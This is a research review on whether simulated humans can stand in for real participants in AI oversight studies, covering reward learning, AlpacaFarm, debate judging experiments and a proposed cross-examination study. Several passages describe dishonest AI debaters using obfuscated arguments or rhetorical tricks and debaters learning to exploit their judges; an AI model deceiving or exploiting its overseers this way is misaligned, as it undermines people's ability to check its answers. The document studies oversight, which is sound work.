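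The team didn't try the rival methods with these people, so we can't tell whether the new method would still beat them when humans give the answers. They did run a small test of this kind on a real robot arm, using five or ten comparisons from a human teacher. The new method lifted a banana in 8 of 10 attempts and opened a drawer in 7 of 10, while a method that learned only from the labelled pairs succeeded in 5 of 10 on each task. The order was the same as in simulation, but ten attempts are too few to be confident about it.

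Results for ratings are similar. In the user study for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, eight people rated clips of Reacher (a simulated arm that reaches for a target), Hopper (another simulated robot), or both. The researchers compared human and simulated ratings on Reacher, and the agents learned only slightly better from the simulated ones.

The simulated and human ratings were very different. The simulated ratings put equal numbers of clips in each class, and clips with similar rewards always got similar ratings, which wasn't true of the human ones. The people chose their own scales, using 4 to 12 classes and sometimes putting only one clip in a class. The new method still did better than an older rating method. On Hopper, its agents earned an average of 1,410 points, compared with 724 for the older method.

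This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on tidy ratings, but weaker evidence about ordinary users, because seven of the eight participants had a background in computing, three of them in reinforcement learning. The researchers also gave participants a ranking of the kinds of behaviour they would see, from a robot that falls over immediately to one that hops several times without falling. The study with people didn't include algorithms that learn from comparisons, which the researchers tested against their method only in simulation, so it can't show that people should rate clips instead of comparing them.

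Cao and colleagues gave their participants even more help by showing them the total reward of each clip, "only as a soft reference". The simulated teacher used the same number. Five volunteers chose between pairs of clips while a robot arm learned to open a window, and the new method again learned faster than the older one. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that showing people such totals brings their answers closer to the partial-return model, so the volunteers' choices may have resembled the simulated teacher's partly because they saw the totals.

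### Language models as raters

Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customers against people before relying on them. They took ten shopping scenarios from their training data and had 30 people evaluate each one. Participants talked to the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy and chose the store they preferred. Llama-3.1-70B, the language model that stood in for customers, chose the same store as the majority in all ten scenarios. Its purchases matched people's 95% of the time.

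The 300 evaluations provide only ten data points on how often the model agrees with the majority, one for each scenario. The model matched the majority in all ten. Random guessing would do this about once in 1,000 tries, so the model was clearly not guessing. But a model that agrees with the majority in only 74% of scenarios would do it about once in 20 tries, so the result is consistent with anything from near-perfect agreement to disagreement in about a quarter of all scenarios.

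Comparing the model with the majority also hides disagreement. If 18 of 30 people prefer the first store and the model picks it too, the model matches the majority but not the other 12 people. This matters for training, where each comparison usually comes from one rater. All ten scenarios were about shopping, but the researchers also used simulated customers to train chatbots that recommended restaurants and university courses.

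The later study with 200 people also supports the simulation. In simulation, training on immediate ratings made customers' decisions worse, and training on hindsight ratings made them better. People's decisions with the two assistants differed in the same direction, which confirmed that people react to misleading answers as predicted. However, participants could only choose between fixed questions with prepared replies, which left them little room to do anything that the simulated customers couldn't. A real customer might have asked for proof, changed their mind about what they needed or gone to another shop.

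Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a much broader check for *AlpacaFarm*, a set of tools for developing chatbot training methods with simulated raters. A simulated rater agreed with the majority of human raters 65% of the time, about as often as an individual person did (66%), and cost far less. The researchers then trained models with a range of methods, once with simulated feedback and once with 10,000 human comparisons. Simulated raters judged the first set of models and people judged the second. The two rankings of the methods were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.98.

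The simulation was less reliable at scoring methods than at ranking them. Simulated raters preferred the best training method's answers to those of a standard reference model about 47% of the time, while people preferred them about 55% of the time. A developer relying on the simulation would have picked the right method but wrongly concluded that people preferred the reference model.

AlpacaFarm also showed that a simulated rater can be too consistent. When developers train a chatbot for too long on a reward model learned from people, its answers eventually get worse even though its predicted reward keeps rising. A single, consistent simulated rater didn't reproduce this. AlpacaFarm reproduced it only by using a mixture of different models and instructions as raters and flipping a quarter of their choices at random.

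Another weakness is that a simulated rater could be easy for a learner to predict just because the two are similar programs. Asghari and colleagues therefore used a simulated rater much larger than the model they trained. They argue that its choices are too complex for the smaller model to capture fully, as people's choices would be. Their best method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what a standard method learned from 200,000. Extrapolating from these results, they project that their method would learn as much from a million choices as the standard method would from a billion.

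The simulation still matches the method in one respect: the simulated rater scores each answer and then draws its choice from the same standard formula that the method's reward model assumes. Real raters may not follow that formula. The same simulated rater also judged the finished models, so a model that had learned to exploit the rater's quirks would have been counted as better. AlpacaFarm's comparison with people suggests that the new method would probably still come out ahead with real raters, but it is an open question whether the gain would be tenfold, let alone thousandfold.

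The method saves choices by picking pairs of answers for which 100 versions of its reward model differ most on which is better, and this could affect how well a simulated rater stands in for a person. In one example, which asked for a comment to be classified as positive or negative, the method picked "positive" and "Neutral" rather than "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A person would find the chosen pair easier to judge. In another example, both answers reached the same conclusion and differed only in their reasoning, so a person would have to read closely and might answer less reliably than the simulated rater does.

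### Language models as judges of debates

Debates are expensive to run with people, so they are a natural use for simulated judges. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models to judge debates between stronger ones. They made about five million model calls across nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and questions about images, whereas human studies had mostly used questions about stories.

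The simulated judges were more accurate with debate than with a single consultant on every task. When the debaters had information that the judges lacked, the judges were also more accurate with debate than when answering alone. The results were mixed when the judges could see everything. In the human experiments, debates also helped most when judges hadn't read the story, so the simulation may be a fair guide to where debate is worth testing on people.

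Khan and colleagues' experiments allow a direct comparison because they used both language models and people as judges. Debate raised the models' accuracy from 48% to 76% and people's from 60% to 88%. The models were less accurate than people with and without debate, but both groups improved by 28 percentage points.

Carro and colleagues found that this doesn't always happen. Many of their human judges started with a false belief, whereas Khan and colleagues' judges hadn't read the story and so had few beliefs about it to change. A simulated judge may therefore be a better substitute for someone who has no opinion yet than for someone who has to change one, but the two sets of experiments also differ in their models, topics and debates.

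The ranking of debate and consultancy also varies somewhat between studies. In Michael and colleagues' study, people who judged GPT-4's arguments were about as accurate with consultancy as with debate. The models that argued in the later simulations were probably more skilful, so the change in ranking may be due more to the debaters than to the judges. Testing this would require showing the same transcripts to people and models.

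### Partners and users who act

So far, the simulated human has only had to judge something. Simulating a person who acts alongside an AI system is harder, because the person and the system respond to each other.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) studied this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a cramped kitchen, where they put onions in a pot, pour the soup into a dish and serve as many dishes as they can. A common way to train an agent for such a game is *self-play*, in which its partner is a copy of itself. Self-play had worked very well for games like chess and Go, where an opponent who plays worse than expected only makes it easier to win.

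An agent trained to play a cooperative cooking game with a copy of itself can do badly with a partner who plays differently. It may wait for its partner to step aside at a particular moment, because the copy always does. A person who doesn't know this convention stays put, and both cooks get stuck.

The researchers recorded people playing together, trained a model to imitate them, and then trained another agent with this model as its partner. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the imitation model, while the agent that had trained with the model did better. In a study with 60 people, that agent again did better overall than the self-play agents, though by less than in simulation.

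The difference was probably smaller with real people because they adapt. A person can notice that the other cook always blocks the same corner and walk round it, whereas the imitation model keeps playing as it did in the recordings. If so, the simulation overestimated the harm from a badly matched partner because its simulated humans couldn't learn. But a simulated human based on even a modest amount of real behaviour was far more useful than one based on the assumption that people play perfectly.

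Language models that pose as users tend to be better users than people are. A model trained to be a helpful assistant usually states its request clearly, answers every question and stays polite. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model on the users' side of real conversations. It made its requests more gradually and less neatly. GPT-4o's success rate on coding and maths problems was 57.4% with this simulated user, compared with 74.6% with a standard one. The study suggests that ordinary simulations make assistants look better than they are.

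In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with real participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using an AI customer service agent that handled online orders. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones, where real people apparently helped it more.

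The simulation's accuracy also varied between groups, and was lowest for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. The agent served speakers of African American Vernacular English less well than speakers of standard American English, and this gap was larger for older people. A developer who looked only at the average for simulated customers would have missed this gap.

### When does the ranking carry over?

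In most of these comparisons, the method that did better in simulation also did better with people. This is limited evidence, because most of the comparisons involved only two methods, and guessing would pick the better one half the time. The teams also chose a method for human testing that had already won clearly in simulation, and a large advantage is more likely to carry over than a small one. AlpacaFarm provides the strongest evidence, because it compared many methods and trained them on both simulated and human feedback.

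There is also a mathematical reason to expect rankings to survive some human error. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* includes a short derivation for its own method. Suppose c is the rating that a clip receives, μ is the average rating that people would give it, and R̂ is the rank that the reward model predicts. The expected error is:

E[(R̂ − c)²] = (R̂ − μ)² + Var(c)

The last term measures how much people's ratings of the clip vary. The reward model can't change it, so training pushes R̂ towards the average, μ. Suppose a poor clip deserves a 2 but its ratings average 2.6, while a good clip deserves a 4 but its ratings average 3.3. Many individual ratings will be in the wrong order, but the averages are in the right order, so with enough ratings the method still learns which clip is better.

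Averaging many ratings doesn't help if people are wrong in the same direction. If most raters prefer a fast, wobbly robot to a slow, steady one, the average ranks them in the wrong order, and more ratings only increase the algorithm's confidence in that order. The slips and random choices that B-Pref simulates do average out. But when raters rewarded copying in 2019, they made a shared error that a simulated rater that uses the true reward would never have made.

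Simulation is also a poor guide for choosing between designs that require people to do different things. Two algorithms that learn from the same comparisons face the same human errors, so those errors don't give either much of an advantage. But if people give descriptions in one design and make comparisons in another, or if one design uses harder questions, the result depends on how well people can do each task, which the simulation's designer has already set in the program.

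Adaptation is harder to judge, because few studies have measured it in both simulated and real people. People worked around an awkward cook in Overcooked and seem to have helped a struggling customer service agent, so simulations without adaptation can be too pessimistic. They can also be too optimistic if real people give up, lose interest or trust the system too much. Most of the paired studies were too short to reveal such changes. Rating the clips for both robots took about an hour, and shopping with one of Liang and colleagues' assistants took about five minutes.

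## Which questions about oversight need real participants?

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have to decide which questions justify one. In 2019, Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* listed seven questions that they thought only experiments with people could answer properly. The questions are about debate as an oversight method, but most of them apply to any method that learns from people's judgements.

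### How far have researchers answered the seven questions?

| Question | Evidence so far | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| How well do people judge debates by default? | They were right 88% of the time about stories they hadn't read, but only about 58% about unfamiliar science | How well they judge problems with many steps |
| Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones? | Confident verdicts are right more often | Whether the same people stay reliable |
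| Does judging skill carry over to other subjects? | One indirect test with an unclear result | Nearly everything |
| Can training improve judges? | Practice made fact-checkers more accurate | Whether training works for debate |
| Which questions do people answer best? | Debate helps most when judges lack information that the debaters have | How to spot unsuitable questions in advance |
| Would limits on debate make it easier to judge? | New rules blocked several dishonest tactics, but style still sways verdicts | How much each rule helps |
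| Do groups judge better than individuals? | Voting helped more than discussion | Whether this holds with new judges |

Irving and Askell hoped for a way to identify good judges without already knowing the right answers, and judges' confidence might be one. Carro and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence in their verdicts from 0 to 100 and discarded the less confident verdicts. Accuracy after a debate rose from 61.3% for all verdicts to 74.0% for those with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the cut-off to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left 27.6% of the verdicts, so a developer would have to collect almost four verdicts for each one it used.

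This method selects verdicts rather than people, and it could fail if a debater learns to make judges confident. In the same experiments, a single AI consultant raised people's confidence without making them more accurate, which gives some reason to worry.

Carro and colleagues tested whether the effect of a debate carries over by having some people read a debate about one claim and then answer a question about a related one. These people were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as those who answered a question about the debated claim itself. The researchers took this as a sign that the benefit transfers, although the result wasn't significantly better than guessing, and the true accuracy on related questions could plausibly be 13 percentage points lower than on the debated ones. Irving and Askell wanted to know whether someone who judges physics debates well would also judge history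 debates well. This experiment couldn't test that because each person saw only one debate.

The best new evidence on limits to debate comes from Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had language models write 68 debates about who committed the crime in four detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, needless jargon, logical fallacies, or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion. The side using the trick sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

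In the study, 369 people each judged one debate. The four tricks tested moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points. Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself, so the study doesn't show which trick a designer should ban.

People were also right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but they never varied the order within a story. They were therefore comparing two stories with two others, and the two pairs may just have differed in difficulty.

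Condorcet's jury theorem implies that if seven judges make independent errors and each is right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 71% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 29% of the time, so voting can make bad judgement worse. Voting also doesn't improve accuracy if all the judges make the same mistakes.

Carro and colleagues saw the problem of shared mistakes in panels of language models, where seven copies of one model judged no better than three. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven with different models and personas, but slightly lowered it in panels of identical models. Discussion didn't improve the accuracy of human groups, and people who discussed a debate with two language models improved only from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance. A designer therefore can't use a simulated jury to predict how a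 human jury will behave.

### A rule for sorting questions

A question about oversight needs real participants if the answer depends on at least one of these:

- a human error that nobody has described yet
- how people adapt to the system
- what people do with an interface

A question about oversight doesn't need real participants if it is about whether an algorithm converges, what debaters with limited computing power can achieve, or how many answers an algorithm needs from people who follow a stated choice model. The assumption about people is part of these questions, and a program can follow it exactly. But a program can make only the mistakes that come from its designer or the data it learned from.

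Obfuscated arguments, the long arguments with a mistake that neither debater can find, raise both kinds of question. Theorists had pointed out years earlier that the best move in a debate might be too hard for any real debater to compute. Barnes and Christiano learned from human debates that dishonest debaters could often create this situation in ordinary language, using a tactic that nobody had built into the experiment. The dishonest debater keeps choosing supporting claims that sound honest and have about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. After enough of these, the debater has either ended up defending something true or collected enough false claims to support the wrong answer.

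Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters can do only efficient calculations, judges can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, roughly those with a written proof that a quick, partly random check can verify. This limit is computational, so more experiments with people wouldn't change it.

Some important decisions may not have a proof of this kind, so people might have to trust what a model has learned from data without checking each case. Barnes and Christiano thought theory or machine-learning experiments would probably be better than human experiments for studying when such trust is justified. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used theory to study obfuscation, but their new rules still need to be tested with human judges.

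Another question that doesn't need human participants is whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, because it concerns how models behave with each other. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats debate as a way to label rewards for training. The judge sees the problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument. The paper also cites a study of four oversight games, in which success rates fell for every method as the supervised system grew stronger.

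The rule correctly classifies two of the cases in earlier sections. Sophie's Kitchen needed real participants, because no designer had thought of a teacher who praises an empty bowl to suggest picking it up. The flaw in volume removal did not, because Bıyık and colleagues found it with mathematics. But the rule would also have required participants for the simplified Overcooked game and for ratings given in hindsight, where the better method had already done better in simulation. The rule identifies results that are unsafe to rely on without participants, though some of those results will turn out to be right.

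A more serious weakness is that nobody can know in advance whether an undescribed error matters, so the rule, taken literally, could justify a human study of almost anything. A reasonable compromise is to run a small pilot whenever people have to make a new kind of judgement, and a large study only if the pilot reveals a problem or the decision is important.

### Objections to human studies

The most common complaint is that samples are often small and unusual. Bowman and colleagues' results on supervising a chatbot came from eight people. Larger studies mostly recruit through websites such as Prolific, where Carro and colleagues accepted only people whose first language was English and whose earlier work had a 95% approval rate.

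Irving and Askell replied that alignment is closer to engineering than to ordinary social science. Developers can choose their judges, train them and drop those who do badly, so a sample needs to resemble the people who will do the judging, not humanity as a whole. This argument works for paid raters, but less well when a chatbot learns from ordinary users or when the question is about values on which groups disagree.

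Experiments also use tasks with known answers, but oversight matters most when nobody knows the answer. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe alignment research as full of "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People who do well on reading-comprehension questions may do badly on fuzzy tasks.

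Irving and Askell proposed starting with questions that experimenters can check and working up to harder ones. Liu and colleagues' design suggests another approach. They had each side in turn use jargon, so they could measure its influence on the verdicts without using the solution to the story. Researchers could run the same test on a question that has no agreed answer. If judges favor whichever side uses the jargon, their verdicts are unreliable, whoever is right. Verdicts that pass this test could still be wrong, because all the judges might share a mistake unrelated to style.

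The results also depend on the skill of the people playing the AI. Someone with little practice at lying may lose a debate that a trained model would win, so a win for the honest side is weak evidence of the judge's ability. Irving and Askell wanted to know how judges do against the *best* debaters, which would mean training new debaters for every task. As with OpenAI's physics debates, this is more reason to doubt the successes than the failures.

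Results can also become outdated. When GPT-4 played the expert in Michael and colleagues' study, it deceived people so poorly that adding an opponent made little difference, but later models may deceive better. People also change as they learn, so Irving and Askell were only partly right that "The algorithms may change; humans will not." Jain and colleagues' raters improved so much with practice that help that had once made them more accurate stopped doing so. Comparisons between methods may hold up longer than exact accuracy figures, and unfavorable results may hold up longest, since judging is likely to get harder as models improve.

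The last objection is that many studies measure the wrong thing. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca et al., 2020) reports two online experiments and one in person on AI systems that explain their advice. A common shortcut for evaluating these systems is to ask people to predict what the AI will decide. Neither the results of such tests nor people's ratings of how much they trusted or liked the AI predicted how well they made real decisions with its help.

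*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) compared AI advice with and without explanations on three datasets. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, but didn't increase the benefit of having it. People at first rated Liang and colleagues' two shopping assistants almost equally, which would have misled anyone using those ratings to choose between them.

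The remedy is to measure the decision itself. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an experiment in which people reviewed court cases with or without an AI assistant. They had ten minutes per case to decide whether it met each legal requirement, and neither group knew what the other had. This task is much closer to real work than answering a question about trust.

Even so, details of the set-up affect what such a study measures. The website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, so it recorded slow readers as having accepted the case. Each group's 204 evaluations came from only about 17 people, because each person reviewed 12 cases.

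### What changed by 2026

In 2019, people had to play the debaters, as in the experiments Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. Models can now write the arguments. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters in Carro and colleagues' study, and language models wrote every speech in Liu and colleagues' detective debates.

Using models as debaters removes several difficulties with human debaters. Judges can't detect a model's lie from hesitation or blushing, a model can argue about a hundred topics in an afternoon, and every judge can read the same text. Cross-examination is also easier to test, because a researcher can give a model the debate up to a certain statement and ask what the statement meant.

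Models instructed to mislead are a weaker test of oversight than models trained to mislead. Liu and colleagues told their models which tricks to use and didn't study whether training would produce them. According to Carro and colleagues' survey of earlier work, training debaters with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy in mathematics in a 2026 experiment, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Human judges may have different weaknesses, and training with them would also reward debaters for finding those weaknesses.

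The judge's role has therefore changed much less than the debater's. Carro and colleagues used models as judges, and these often knew the facts already. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 85% to 90%. Neither result measures how much debate helps people.

### Who is planning these experiments?

The most detailed public plan is the *Cognitive Science* agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. It builds directly on Irving and Askell's list. Its questions include whether developers should give more weight to confident raters, whether raters should talk to each other before they judge, how long they should spend on each answer, and whether people can judge a stronger model better by questioning it.

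In the agenda, UK AISI also asks for tests of particular debate rules. It wants to know whether the benefit of cross-examination can be reproduced, because later human experiments such as Michael and colleagues' didn't use it. It also asks for a first test of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate with people, and wants researchers to check whether small changes to what participants see change the outcome a lot.

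Another part of the agenda concerns people who audit suspicious actions by AI systems. Almost everything they see will be harmless, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare action that isn't. Studying this problem clearly requires participants under the sorting rule, because the problem is how people change over hours of uneventful work.

*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at AISI and several universities, calls for research on five weaknesses in human supervision: biased judgement, disagreement about values, limited attention, difficulty imagining what would have happened otherwise, and lack of expertise. The same two researchers and others planned a 2026 workshop, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, where one of the four questions was what human feedback measures. They wrote that cognitive science had so far played a limited role in how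 developers build the most advanced AI systems.

Alignment research has funding, but it's less clear how much of it pays for experiments like these. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

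UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications and lists cognitive science among the funded fields. The three projects it describes are about an AI system that checks hypotheses, the economics of rules and incentives, and more predictable training. None of the descriptions mentions human participants. The announcement promised a new round in the summer of 2026, but the project's page now says that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely this year, though other academic grants are expected.

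### A plan for testing cross-examination

Cross-examination is a good candidate for a new study, because human debates led to the rule but nobody has measured how much it helps. The study could test whether cross-examination makes people more accurate when a dishonest AI debater uses ambiguous language.

The researchers would start with a simulation. They would collect about 100 questions with known answers that most people don't know, such as physics puzzles, then generate a debate for each and finish it in two ways. In one, the honest debater cross-examines saved copies of its opponent. In the other, both debaters get the same number of extra words for ordinary argument, so that people don't do better just because they read more.

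Language models would then judge both versions. This can show whether the software works, whether the questions are too easy, and whether the dishonest debater uses ambiguity. If the debater doesn't, there is no ambiguity for cross-examination to resolve, and recruiting participants would be a waste.

The simulated verdicts shouldn't decide which debates people see. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if the trick shifted at least one of six models' verdicts in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. This saved them from testing tricks that did nothing, but their 8.6 points were measured on debates selected for being persuasive. A study that kept only the debates where cross-examination helped a model would probably overestimate its benefit in the same way.

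About 30 participants would then judge debates while thinking aloud, so that the researchers could find mistakes that nobody has put into a simulation, such as skipping the cross-examination or treating every contradiction as a lie. If one person in ten makes a particular mistake, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 will make it. The researchers would fix the interface and leave these participants out of the final results.

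In the main experiment, new participants would each be randomly assigned to judge one debate with or without cross-examination. The main result would be whether they pick the right answer. Confidence and reading time would be secondary, because neither is a reliable substitute for accuracy.

The number of people depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation is:

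n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies without and with cross-examination. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of mistaking chance for a real effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. Based on Carro and colleagues' results, accuracy without cross-examination might be about 60%.

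| Accuracy with cross-examination | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1,467 | 2,934 |
| 70% | 353 | 706 |
| 75% | 149 | 298 |
| 80% | 79 | 158 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many people. An improvement of ten points seems a sensible target, since a smaller one might not justify the longer debates. Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of their 400 participants, mainly to remove careless readers. With the same exclusion rate, the researchers should recruit about 770 people. If they also paid at most $5 each, this would cost up to $3,850 plus the website's fees.

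Liu and colleagues planned for only 40 people per group, too few to reliably detect a shift of 8.6 points from a single trick. If people would normally accuse each suspect half the time, that shift means they accuse a suspect 58.6% of the time when that suspect's accuser uses the trick and 41.4% when the other side does. Detecting this gap takes about 129 people per group. With 40, the chance of a significant result is about one in three, so it isn't surprising that none of the four tricks had a statistically significant effect.

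Standard labels for effect sizes can be misleading. Carro and colleagues planned for a "medium" effect, which required at least 200 people across ten groups. Between two groups with accuracy near 60%, an effect of that size would be a difference of about 25 percentage points.

Having each person judge several debates would reduce recruitment, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the researchers would need more answers in total. If each person gives m answers with a correlation of ρ, the total must be 1 + (m − 1) × ρ times as large. With four debates each and a correlation of 0.1, that is 1.3 times as many, or 459 answers per group, which takes about 115 people instead of 353. People may also get better or more careless as they go, so the researchers would need to compare answers from everyone's first debate separately.

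If judges fail in a way that suggests a better rule, the researchers would have to test that rule on new people, since the original judges already know the trick. They should also repeat the experiment with a dishonest debater that has practised against cross-examination, because one that had never faced the rule might lose only until it adapted.
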